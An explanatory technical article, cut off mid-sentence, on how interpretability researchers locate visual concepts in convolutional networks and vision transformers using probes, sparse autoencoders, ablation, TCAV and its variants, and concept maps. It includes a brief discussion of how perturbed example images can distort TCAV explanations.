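# Locating visual concepts in the layers of vision transformers and convolutional networks

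## What it means to locate a concept in an image model

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a photograph and, through many layers of arithmetic, computes a score for each category on a fixed list. Training sets the numbers in those layers, and nobody writes in a rule for "wheel". Yet researchers find parts of trained networks that respond to wheels, stripes or faces. Working out where such responses arise is an old task of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models. In this setting, a concept is a property that a person can name or recognise in images, such as a colour, texture, part, object or scene. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define the word more widely as any distinct and reusable unit of information, which allows for concepts that have no human name. Most research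 studies concepts that people can name.

A network can classify an image correctly by relying on irrelevant evidence, for instance by labeling a bird a waterbird because of the water behind it. A researcher who knows where the network represents "water" can test for that shortcut and sometimes remove it.

### One photograph through two networks

Take a photograph of a school bus, cropped to 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, which makes 150,528 numbers.

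In a convolutional network, small filters slide across this array, and at every position each filter computes a weighted sum of the numbers under it. The grid of results from one filter is a feature map, and each feature map is one channel, or unit, of the layer. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced a family of such networks, among them the 50-layer ResNet-50. Its first layer has 64 filters of 7×7 pixels that move two pixels at a time, so the bus becomes a 112×112 grid with 64 numbers at each position. A pooling step then keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood, and four stages of further filters follow. The grid shrinks as the number of units grows:

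| Part of ResNet-50 | Grid of positions | Units | Width of the image region that can affect one position |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 112×112 | 64 | 7 pixels |
| Stage 1 | 56×56 | 256 | 35 pixels |
| Stage 2 | 28×28 | 512 | 91–99 pixels |
| Stage 3 | 14×14 | 1,024 | 267–291 pixels |
| Stage 4 | 7×7 | 2,048 | 427–483 pixels |

The last column gives the theoretical receptive field, calculated from the filter sizes and step lengths. Some values are ranges because the result depends on which filter in a block takes the longer step. A 3×3 filter in a late layer covers nine positions, but each position summarises a patch of the photograph. By the end of stage 3, the receptive field is wider than the crop. After stage 4, the network averages each of the 2,048 channels over the 49 remaining positions, which discards the remaining layout. A final layer turns these averages into scores for 1,000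 categories.

A vision transformer treats the same photograph as a sequence. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the image into squares. With 16-pixel squares, the bus yields 14×14 = 196 of them. A learned linear map turns the pixels of each square into a vector of 768 numbers, the patch token, and the model adds a learned vector that marks the square's position. One more vector, the class token, joins the sequence without any square of its own. The result is an array of 197×768 numbers, and in the standard "Base" model it keeps that shape through all 12 layers. Each layer updates the array $z$ in two steps:

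$$z' = z + \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(z)), \qquad z_{\text{next}} = z' + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'))$$

LN rescales the numbers to keep them in a steady range. Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a weight for every token in the sequence, mixes their contents in those proportions, and adds the mixture to the token's vector. It does this twelve times in parallel, with different learned parameters. The MLP, a small two-layer network, then works on each token separately, expanding its 768 numbers to 3,072 and compressing them back to 768. Because both steps add to the existing vector, a token's vector after any layer equals its starting vector plus everything added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. At the end, only the class token's vector goes to the classifier.

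The two designs differ most in how far information can travel within a layer. A ResNet position can draw on distant parts of the image only after many layers. In a transformer's first layer, a token covering the front wheel can already take in information from a token covering the sky. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that only the transformer's MLP steps are local.

### Two senses of "where"

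Locating a concept such as "wheel" can mean finding it in the network or in the picture. In the network, its location is a layer and a unit or combination of units within that layer. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) located concepts this way by tracing a school-bus image through a version of CLIP, a transformer that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Colours and textures such as "blue" and "grid" came first, then wheels and windows, then whole vehicles. In the picture, the location is a set of pixels, such as the two dark discs along the bottom edge.

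The feature vector joins the two senses. It consists of the activations of all the units of a layer at one image position. The last stage of ResNet-50 has 49 of these vectors, each with 2,048 numbers, and in the transformer each token is one feature vector. A researcher who has found a wheel unit can colour each position by that unit's activation and lay the resulting map over the photograph.

Such a map shows where the unit is active, but the pixels that caused the activation may be elsewhere. The theoretical receptive field does little to locate them, because in late layers it covers the whole image. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) therefore uses a feature's effective receptive field in a particular image, which scores each pixel or patch by how much it contributed to the feature's activation in that image. In convolutional networks, this influence tends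 to be concentrated in a region much smaller than the theoretical receptive field. In transformers, the active token can be far from the pixels that activated it (such features are called non-local), and the class token has no position in the image.

### Decodable, sensitive, used

Statements that a layer "represents" wheels conflate three claims. The concept may be decodable from the layer, meaning that another program can detect it from the activations. The output may be sensitive to the concept at that layer, meaning that the score changes when the activations move slightly in the concept's direction. Or the model may use the concept, meaning that the concept's activation contributes to the model's actual output.

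A layer of two units is enough to pull these apart. Let $a_w$ be 1 when the picture contains wheels and 0 otherwise, let $a_y$ do the same for yellow, and let the network's score for "bus" be

$$s = 3a_w + 0 \cdot a_y$$

Researchers usually decode a property with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations to predict it. A probe for yellow would reach perfect accuracy here by reading $a_y$. But the bus score does not depend on $a_y$, so yellow can be decoded even though the model does not use it to compute that score.

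A score's sensitivity to a concept can also differ from how much the concept contributes to the score for a given image. If the score is instead $s = 3a_w + 2a_y$ and the input is a white bus, the slope of the score with respect to yellow is 2, but $a_y$ is already zero, so yellow contributes nothing. The opposite can happen when a response saturates. If $s$ is the smaller of $a_y$ and 1, and a more graded yellow unit has $a_y = 3$, a small change in $a_y$ leaves the score at 1, but removing yellow lowers it to 0.

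Decodability can be even weaker evidence than the toy example suggests. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes representations from which the experimenters had excluded the concept's own feature. When the concept was uncorrelated with the model's main task, a probe for it performed at chance, about 50%. The probe's accuracy rose with the correlation in the data because the probe was using the main-task feature instead. If nearly everything with wheels in the training pictures were yellow, a probe for yellow could do well using only the wheel unit.

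Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, concluded that probing a language model can show that a representation correlates with a property, but not whether the model uses that property to make predictions. In the interventions he reviews, some probes picked out features that the model uses and others did not. His argument does not depend on the input being text.

### Why directions, and how a sparse autoencoder finds them

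The toy layer had a separate unit for each concept, but real layers seldom do. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a unit in InceptionV1, an early convolutional classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether a shared look explained this, they generated images that drive the unit strongly, and found that whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts were separate triggers. A unit that responds to several unrelated things like this is called polysemantic. Polysemantic units make a computation harder to trace, because a link between two units with five meanings each could stand for any of 25 connections.

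The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than the layer has units. In a layer that again has two units, each concept can be written as a direction, meaning a pattern of activation across the units. If wheels are (1, 0) and yellow is (0, 1), a third concept, such as windows, has to share these units. At (0.7, 0.7), it activates both. A 768-dimensional space has only 768 exactly perpendicular directions but very many nearly perpendicular ones, and the overlaps do little harm as long as few concepts are present at once.

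Superposition remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic units do not prove it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a research note on the Alignment Forum, lists other ways units can become polysemantic, the simplest of which is rotation. If wheels are represented at (0.7, 0.7) and yellow at (0.7, −0.7), the two directions are perpendicular and fit in two dimensions without superposition, yet the first unit responds to both concepts. Transformers are prone to this because no operation on the residual stream singles out its individual dimensions.

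On either account the sensible thing to look for is a direction $v$ in the layer's activation space, with the product $v \cdot h$ measuring how strongly the concept is present in a feature vector $h$. Given example images of a concept, a researcher can fit such a direction directly (a concept activation vector). A sparse autoencoder searches for many directions at once and needs no examples or labels. It is a small network with two parts:

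$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b)), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

The encoder turns the feature vector into a much longer list $z$; with 768 dimensions and an eightfold expansion, $z$ has 6,144 entries. ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder rebuilds the original vector by adding up one learned direction for each active entry, in proportion to its value. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

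$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction and the sum penalises activity, so the loss is lowest when a few entries out of thousands describe each vector. The decoder's directions usually have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making all the entries tiny and the directions long. The penalty also lowers the values of entries that should be active. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries.

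Each entry is an unnamed sparse feature, so someone has to look at the images that activate it most and decide what they share. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, tested whether this is easier than naming raw units. They trained autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers, then rated a mixture of units and sparse features, 640 displays per layer, without knowing which was which. Sixteen people from outside the field did the same rating task. Both groups found the sparse features more interpretable in every layer, though less so in the middle of the network than at either end.

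That evidence suggests that people can interpret the features, but it doesn't show that the network uses them. Barez and colleagues warn that many features from sparse autoencoders may have no causal role. Several entries in an autoencoder's dictionary may also duplicate one another, and in a poorly tuned autoencoder, between a tenth and a half of the entries almost never activate.

### Ablation, insertion and deletion

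To test whether a model uses a concept, researchers change its internal activations. In ablation, they set a unit or sparse feature to zero, or to its average or median over many images, and record what changes downstream. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Visual Mind*, describe a photograph of a waterbird on land that a CLIP-based classifier labelled a landbird with 54% confidence. "Tree" and "rock" were among the strongest sparse features. Setting both to zero changed the label to waterbird, with 89% confidence, while increasing both produced landbird at 94%. The result is strong evidence that the background affected the label for this picture, but one chosen picture is little evidence of how the model generally behaves.

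Larger tests need a control, because damaging any part of a network may hurt its performance. Chen and colleagues ablated ten sparse features that their method ranked as important, by setting each to its average value, and measured the effect across 50 ImageNet categories. CLIP's accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.22, but was 0.66 when they ablated random features instead. The effect was much smaller in DINO, a transformer trained without labels, where accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.62, compared with 0.73 for random features.

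Ablation can check a probe in the same way. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that removing the sparse features used by both a probe and the model changed the model's output far more than removing the same number of features used only by the probe. Much of what the probe relied on had little effect on the model's output.

The replacement value matters because zero is normal for a sparse feature, but a raw unit may rarely be at zero, and forcing it there can disturb the network in ways unrelated to the concept. A null result is also ambiguous, since other parts of a network sometimes compensate for the missing one.

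For a whole set of features $C$, researchers often report faithfulness on a common scale:

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is a score (such as the one for "bus"), $G$ is the full set of features, $\varnothing$ is the empty set, and $m(C)$ is the score when every feature outside $C$ is ablated. If the score is 10 for the full network, 2 with every feature ablated, and 8 with only $C$ intact, the faithfulness of $C$ is 0.75.

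Insertion and deletion tests evaluate how well an attribution method ranks parts of an image or network by importance. The method gives each pixel, unit or earlier feature a share of the credit for an output or activation, and the shares determine the ranking. An insertion test adds patches to a blank image, most important first, and records how fast the output or activation recovers. A deletion test removes patches from the full image in the same order and records how fast it falls. A good ranking produces a steep rise or fall, which the area under the curve summarizes in one number. Kim, Han and Kwak applied these tests inside the network, inserting and deleting concepts at one layer and measuring the match to a target concept at a later one. Some of their insertion curves rose above the level of the intact network because the concepts that counted against the target had not yet been added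 back. Partly blank images are unlike the training images, so these tests are better for comparing two rankings than for showing that a single ranking is correct.

### "Bottom-up" and "top-down"

Attribution can be computed backwards or forwards through a network, and the names for these directions are confusing. From here on, top-down propagation means passing shares of attribution backwards from an output or internal feature towards the pixels, and bottom-up propagation means building them forwards from the pixels, layer by layer.

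Li and colleagues use "bottom-up" and "top-down" in a different sense. For them, working bottom-up means tracing circuits, the links from one component to the next, and working top-down means reading concepts from a layer's representation as a whole. A sparse autoencoder is therefore a top-down tool in their sense, although it propagates nothing backwards. In statistics, bottom-up clustering merges single items into ever larger groups, and top-down clustering splits one large group into smaller ones. More than one of these meanings can apply to the same paper. Kim, Han and Kwak build attribution forwards from the pixels in convolutional networks and pass it backwards in transformers, and they group feature vectors with bisecting k-means, which is top-down in the statistical sense because it works by splitting.

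## Scoring a layer's sensitivity to a concept from example images

A researcher can look for a concept such as "striped" in a layer by supplying pictures of it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a procedure for this called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. It fits a direction for the concept in one layer, then checks whether moving the layer's activations in that direction would raise the score of a class. TCAV doesn't require retraining the network, and it can test concepts that aren't labeled in the training data.

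### From example images to a score

To score how sensitive a layer is to the concept "striped" for the class "zebra", the analyst collects a few dozen photographs of striped things and a similar number of random photographs, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations at that layer, $l$. In a convolutional network, Kim and colleagues flatten the layer's activations into a single vector. For the third stage of ResNet-50, each photograph then has one vector of 14×14×1,024 = 200,704 numbers instead of 196 separate feature vectors.

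A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV), $v$, is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points to the striped side.

The analyst then turns to photographs of zebras. For a photograph $x$, let $f_l(x)$ be the activations at layer $l$, and let $h_{l,k}$ be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the logit of class $k$ (its raw score, before the network converts scores to probabilities). The concept sensitivity is the slope of the logit along the CAV:

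$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images, $X_k$, for which this slope is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

If five zebra photographs have sensitivities of +0.4, +0.1, +0.2, −0.3 and +0.5, the score is 0.8 because four of the five are positive. The same derivative can also be computed for a feature in a later layer instead of the class logit.

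Any two sets of images, even random ones, yield a vector, so a high score may mean nothing. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with fresh random images, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, with a stricter threshold to allow for multiple tests. Later studies often compare the concept's scores with those of CAVs fitted to two sets of random images, because the average score for such CAVs is not always exactly 0.5. In GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), "dotted" scored high for zebras at one middle layer, but the result was not statistically significant. A significant result rules out an arbitrary direction but does not establish that the direction represents only stripes.

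Many of the results that passed the test were unsurprising, such as the fire engine class being sensitive to "red". Others suggested biases, such as the apron class being sensitive to "female" and the ping-pong ball class to a particular race.

The paper's best evidence comes from an experiment in which the networks' reliance on each concept could be checked separately. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption printed on each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, which a network should still classify well if it had relied on the image rather than the caption. For cabs, accuracy without captions was high however often the captions had been wrong, and so was the TCAV score of the image concept. For cucumbers, both rose as the captions became less reliable.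 Fifty people who looked at saliency maps (pixel-by-pixel importance maps) from two of the four networks identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But a printed word looks very different from a cucumber, so the experiment doesn't show how well TCAV works for concepts that resemble each other.

### What a count of signs leaves out

The score of 0.8 does not reflect the size of the sensitivities. Four values of +0.01 and one of −3 would also score 0.8, but their average is −0.59, compared with +0.18 for the original five. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge) uses the average instead, which keeps the magnitude but lets a few extreme images dominate.

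TCAV counts a slope of exactly zero the same as a negative one. In the earlier bus examples, it would therefore count the saturated image against yellow, even though yellow raised that image's score. It would also count the white bus in favour of yellow, although the bus has no yellow on it.

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifier's accuracy as a test of whether a network encodes a concept, and the sensitivity scores as a test of whether the network uses it. The accuracy does measure whether the concept can be decoded, but the scores don't establish that the network uses it, because they are slopes and measure only sensitivity.

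### Opposite verdicts from different layers

The classifier finds a new direction at every layer, and these directions can affect the output differently. Suppose a late layer has two units, $u$ and $w$, and the class logit is $u - 2w$. If a step along the earlier layer's "striped" direction raises only $u$, the sensitivity there is positive. If the late layer's "striped" direction is (0.7, 0.7), the sensitivity there is 0.7 − 1.4 = −0.7. The earlier layer then scores 1 and the later one scores 0, even if both classifiers separate striped pictures perfectly.

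Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, gave this problem a precise form. Let $f$ be the part of the network between two layers, with activations $a_1$ and $a_2$. Two concept vectors are consistent if, for every image,

$$f(a_1 + v_1) = a_2 + v_2$$

In words, a step along the first vector must have the same effect as a step along the second. Nicolson and colleagues proved that this is possible only if $f$ is linear, apart from a component that repeats exactly with every step of $v_1$. Ordinary layers don't meet that condition. A ReLU, for instance, passes on a change in a positive activation but blocks a change in a negative one, so the same step has different effects on different images.

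They also measured the mismatch for "striped" in a ResNet-50, using steps about 1% of the average size of the activations. Ordinary CAVs matched each other better than random vectors did, but some error remained even when they optimised the second vector to match the first. They speculate that CAVs at different layers capture different components of a concept. Images generated to excite the "car" CAVs fit this idea, showing box-like shapes at earlier layers and recognisable sections of cars at later ones.

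To test whether the mismatch leads to wrong conclusions, Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, a set of artificial images whose classes have known definitions. Each image contains four objects that vary in shape, colour and texture, and each class is a combination of these properties, such as "solid red squares". Because every combination has a class, a network must represent each property to reach high accuracy. Their network, which had six convolutional layers, reached 99.98% accuracy.

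For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at the fourth convolutional layer and a negative one at the fifth. The shape classifiers were more than 93% accurate at every layer tested, so poor decoding does not explain the reversal. The negative result fits the class definition better, because a cross is not a square. With a network trained on photographs, an analyst would have no such definition to check the results against. In the ResNet-50, "striped" appeared to raise the logits of tigers and leopards at a layer near the output, while earlier layers showed no sensitivity to it, even though the classifiers were again accurate at every layer.

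Nicolson and colleagues measure agreement between layers as $|2(p - 0.5)|$, where $p$ is the share of layers whose score is above that of random vectors. The measure is 1 when all layers agree and 0 when they split evenly; six layers against two gives 0.5. It averaged 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts. Even splits were rare, but 23% of the combinations in Elements and 14% in ImageNet scored 0.5 or lower, meaning that at least a quarter of the layers were on each side.

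### Reading a layer-by-layer curve

Researchers often plot TCAV scores from the first layer to the last, but the peak doesn't establish where the network represents the concept. The score is the fraction of images with a positive slope along the direction the classifier found at that layer, so it can rise from 0.6 to 0.9 at a later layer without the concept contributing more. The slope may have changed, or the direction may represent something different at the later layer.

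At the end of the curve, where no non-linear step remains before the logit, the gradient is the same for every image, so a single CAV can score only 0 or 1. An average over many runs then measures how often the random draws gave a positive slope, and no longer reflects differences between the zebra images. Nicolson and colleagues leave such layers out.

*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) treats variation between layers as a defect to remove. The method compresses each layer's CAVs to a common length, trains the compressed versions of the same concept to resemble each other, and merges them into one global vector. A decoder for each layer turns the global vector back into a direction in that layer, which is then used in the usual TCAV calculation. The resulting scores vary less between layers, but the training objective penalises that variance, with three times the weight of the term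 that preserves the original directions. The method would smooth away real differences too, so a flat curve from it is not evidence that the network is equally sensitive to the concept at every layer.

A plot of concept scores by layer is usually more useful as a set of repeated tests. If the CAVs classify new images well at several layers and the significant scores agree on whether the concept's influence is positive or negative, that direction is more credible than if only one layer had been tested. If the scores conflict, there may be no good reason to prefer one layer. In a skin-cancer classifier that Nicolson and colleagues examined, a ruler in the photograph had a positive influence on the "malignant" output at one layer and a negative influence at a later one, although the accuracies of the two CAVs differed by less than one percentage point.

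### Directions that encode more than their label

A CAV is named after the concept its example images show, but it may also encode other things those images share. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement, and tested it by varying the association between red and triangles in the Elements dataset. In one version the two were independent, in another only triangles could be red, and in the last all triangles were red and nothing else was. They compared CAVs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The red and triangle CAVs had no positive similarity in the first version and a small one in the second. In the last, they were almost as similar as CAVs fitted repeatedly to the same concept. CAVs for mutually exclusive colours pointed away from each other, so the "red" CAV also encoded "not blue" and "not green".

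Entanglement also changed the TCAV scores. The class "striped triangles" depends only on stripes and triangles, and in the independent version of the dataset only those two concepts scored high across several layers. When only triangles could be red, "red" scored high as well. Nicolson and colleagues consider this misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles and so probably did not rely on red. That argument isn't conclusive, because red guarantees a triangle in this dataset, so a network could use red as extra evidence without making a mistake. Ablating the red direction would better test whether the network relies on red, which the TCAV score alone cannot show.

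A direction can also depend on where the concept appears. A flattened convolutional layer has separate numbers for each image position, so a classifier trained on pictures with stripes on the left can learn the position as well as the stripes. Nicolson and colleagues showed this by folding the CAV back into a grid and calculating its length at each position. (A later method, Visual-TCAV, maps the concept in individual photographs.) They also used position-specific CAVs to show that the network was sensitive to stripes in some positions and not others. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the CAV for stripes on the left scored high, while the one for stripes on the right often scored no higher than random vectors. A vision transformer trained on the same images showed a similar but much weaker effect, a result they describe as preliminary.

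The skin-cancer classifier shows that these problems can occur even when the results look plausible. Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to detect melanoma and fitted CAVs for features that dermatologists look for. The scores for irregular features were high for malignant images, consistent with medical knowledge, and many agreed across layers. But with random images as the negative set, the CAVs were only 50–65% accurate. Using images in which experts had marked the feature as absent raised accuracy to 60–75%, but the CAV for "regular vascular structures" was then most similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures". The researchers suspect that the shared negative images caused this similarity. They concluded that neither set of CAVs could give meaningful scores for the medical concepts, despite the scores' significance, agreement between layers and agreement with medical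 knowledge. They recommend testing several layers, comparing the CAVs of related concepts, and checking whether the vectors depend on position.

### Variation from the random images

Even with the layer and the concept pictures fixed, each new draw of random images gives a slightly different CAV. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) proves that, for a common type of classifier, the variance of the CAV falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images. The paper's experiments, which included ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, followed this pattern. The variance of each image's sensitivity falls at the same rate.

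In many of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the variance of the TCAV score fell at first as random images were added, then levelled off. They attribute this to images whose true sensitivity is at or near zero. If the true value is exactly zero, a better CAV brings the estimate closer to zero, but the estimate is still as likely to be positive as negative. These images also share the same CAV, so their signs can change together. Suppose that 60 of 100 zebra photographs are clearly positive, 20 are clearly negative, and 20 are borderline and flip as a group. The score will be 0.6 on some draws of random images and 0.8 on others, however many random images the analyst adds.

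Averaging the TCAV score over $s$ independent runs reduces its variance in proportion to $1/s$. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend dividing a fixed supply of random images among several runs of modest size to get a stable score. An analyst who needs a stable direction, for instance to steer a model by adding the vector to its activations, should put all the images into one fit. For this they favour a simpler CAV, the average activation on concept images minus the average on random images, which varied least for a given amount of computing.

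Schnoor and colleagues change the score itself. In α-TCAV, each image casts a graded vote instead of counting as 0 or 1:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S(x_i)}{\tau_i}\right)$$

$m$ is the number of class images, and $\tau_i$ is the standard deviation of image $i$'s sensitivity over repeated draws of the CAV. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The constant $\kappa$ sets how sharp the vote is, and a very large $\kappa$ gives the original count.

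Schnoor and colleagues single out two values of $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 1$, each vote is the probability that the image's true sensitivity is positive, assuming normally distributed noise and no prior preference for either sign. With $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, the score has the same expected value as an average of $s$ runs that split the images among them, and its variance is no larger under the same noise model.

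The five zebras from earlier show the difference. For the table, we assume that each sensitivity has a standard deviation of 0.2 and that the averaged version uses five runs. The last column gives the variance of the vote for an image whose true sensitivity is zero.

| Scoring rule | Score for the five zebras | Variance of a neutral image's vote |
|---|---|---|
| Count of signs, one CAV | 0.80 | 0.25 |
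| Count of signs, average of five CAVs | 0.65 (expected) | 0.05 |
| α-TCAV matched to five runs | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| α-TCAV with $\kappa = 1$ | 0.71 | 0.08 |

With graded votes, the zebra with a sensitivity of +0.1 counts less than the one with +0.5. This reduces the instability but does not eliminate it. With $\kappa = 1$, the vote of a neutral image is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however many random images the analyst adds. The score also does not measure the size of an effect. Because the formula divides by the noise, a tiny sensitivity that the analyst has estimated very precisely can receive a vote close to 1.

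In tests on bird photographs, with ten attributes and ten species, the matched version had the lowest variance of the methods compared and barely changed the ranking of concepts. Schnoor and colleagues advise fitting one CAV with all the available images, which works better than splitting them when the score uses graded votes. Splitting the images, as Wenkmann and Garreau recommend, helps when the analyst counts signs.

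The bird experiments also revealed an error that neither remedy addresses. Schnoor and colleagues computed one reference direction from all images with and without an attribute, and another by comparing images within each species and weighting the species equally. The share of images with positive sensitivity could differ considerably between the two. A CAV converges on a direction as more data is added, but that direction may partly reflect which species have the attribute.

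### Regions instead of directions

All these scores assume that a flat boundary can separate images with the concept from images without it. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, point out that training a network does not require this. For example, a layer might place tigers at (0, 0), zebras at (1, 1), lions at (0, 1) and cows at (1, 0). A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, so the network can tell all four apart. But the striped animals, tigers and zebras, are at opposite corners, so no single line separates them from lions and cows. The best line puts one of the four animals on the wrong side.

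Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region. They start from a kernel $\kappa(h, h')$ (unrelated to the constant in α-TCAV), a function that grows as two activation vectors get closer. For $n$ images with the concept and $n$ without it, the concept density at a point $h$ is

$$\rho(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \kappa(h, h_i^{+}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \kappa(h, h_i^{-})$$

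The density is positive where concept examples predominate, so the tiger and zebra corners can both belong to the "striped" region. In practice, a support vector classifier saves computation by drawing the boundary from a subset of the examples. The TCAR score for a class is the share of its images whose activations fall inside the region.

The regions described the layout of concepts substantially more accurately than CAVs did, and the TCAR scores agreed better with human annotations of which concepts belong to which classes. But TCAR doesn't use gradients. If a layer encodes stripes and the rest of the network doesn't use them, zebras will still fall inside the "striped" region and score close to 1. TCAR is therefore a more flexible measure of decodability, but it cannot replace TCAV as a measure of sensitivity. Its agreement with human annotations is to be expected, because it measures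 whether the concept is present.

### Attacks on the example images

Since the CAV depends on a few dozen pictures, someone who alters those pictures can change the explanation without touching the network. Brown and Kvinge did this with perturbations of at most 8 brightness levels out of 255 in each colour value. For each concept image $x$, they searched for a small change $\delta$ that minimises

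$$\lVert f_l(x + \delta) - \mu \rVert$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation vector of another set of images. If those images are unrelated to the concept, the attack hides a real sensitivity. If they show a different concept, the CAV shifts towards that concept while keeping its old name.

In InceptionV1, shifting pictures of corgis towards the texture "honeycombed" raised the honeycomb class's average sensitivity to "corgi" at every layer tested. Altering pictures of scales made snake classes look much less sensitive to "scaly", although for green snakes the effect was marginal at one layer and large at the next.

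An attacker does not need access to the network under study. Perturbations that Brown and Kvinge computed on InceptionV1 also removed the zebra class's apparent sensitivity to stripes in MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, and in a vision transformer. An attacker could therefore target a shared public collection of concept images. Ordinary random noise added to the concept images also changed the TCAV results, so the weakness matters even without an attacker.

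## Mapping where in the image a layer registers a concept

A TCAV score summarises a whole class of photographs and doesn't show where the concept appears in any of them. If "striped" scores high for zebras, the layer may be responding to the animals' coats or to the fences behind them. A concept map helps distinguish these possibilities by showing where in a single photograph the layer's activations align with the concept's direction.

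### From a direction to a map

To make the map, an analyst takes the dot product of the concept's direction and the feature vector at each position, which gives one number per position. The analyst then rescales these numbers and enlarges the grid to the size of the image. In the last stage of ResNet-50, the map has only 49 numbers before it is enlarged.

De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, worked out a version for convolutional networks. They start from the simpler CAV that Wenkmann and Garreau favour, a difference between two averages, and average it over all positions. That leaves one weight per unit and removes the dependence on position that Nicolson and colleagues found in ordinary CAVs. If $F_i$ is the feature map of unit $i$ and $p_i$ is its weight, the concept map is

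$$M = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_i p_i F_i\right)$$

Suppose a layer has two units, with weights 2 and −1 for "striped", and four positions with activations (3, 0), (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 2). The weighted sums are 6, 3, 1 and −2, and ReLU changes the last to 0.

How bright a position looks depends on how the map is rescaled. De Santis and colleagues set a lower bound from the maps of random images and an upper bound from the maps of the concept's example images, and clip values outside them. With bounds of 1 and 5, the four positions become 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. Stretching each map between its own minimum and maximum would be simpler, but it would make at least one position bright in every photograph, even those without the concept. In a test with printed tags, maps scaled that way had an average brightness of 0.44 on photographs without the "C" tag, compared with 0.003 for maps scaled with the shared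 bounds.

The map doesn't depend on a class, so the "striped" map of a photograph is the same whether the analyst is studying zebras or tigers. It shows only that the concept can be decoded at those positions. Any entanglement in the CAV also carries over to the map. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan et al., 2026) reduces this problem by separating the concept from its surroundings. A language model proposes attributes for each class, a segmentation model outlines them in photographs, and the direction is computed from the outlined regions alone. On a ResNet-50, replacing these directions with Visual-TCAV's whole-image ones, while keeping the rest of the method, lowered the insertion score from 59.2 to 57.0 and raised the deletion score, where lower is better, from 8.3 to 10.6.

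Maps from earlier layers are finer. In a 224-pixel photograph, each grid position corresponds to a square of 8×8 pixels on a 28×28 grid and 32×32 pixels on a 7×7 grid. Earlier positions also have smaller receptive fields, so the activation stays closer to the pixels that caused it. For a photograph of a church interior, De Santis and colleagues got more detailed maps of the pews from earlier layers. But a fine grid doesn't help if the layer doesn't yet register the concept, and their maps of "car" from early layers were poor.

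### From a map to a share of the score

A bright region may contribute nothing to the output. To estimate its contribution, De Santis and colleagues adapt integrated gradients, an attribution method originally designed for pixels, to a layer's activations. An ordinary gradient is the slope of the class logit $z_k$ at the actual activations $F$. Integrated gradients instead scale the activations up from zero and average the slope along the way:

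$$\text{IG}^k = F \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_k(\alpha F)}{\partial F}\, d\alpha$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries. Averaging the slope along the path solves the problem of the saturated bus from earlier, where the score was the smaller of $a_y$ and 1, and $a_y$ was 3. The slope at 3 is zero, but on the way up from zero it is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 after that, so its average is 1/3. Multiplying this average by 3 gives 1, which is how much the score would drop without yellow. Over a whole layer, the attributions add up to the difference between the class's logit and what it would be with every activation at zero.

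The method then keeps only the positive attributions. It rescales them to sum to 1 for the class whose logit rose most, and to proportionally less for the others. The concept's share of class $k$ is

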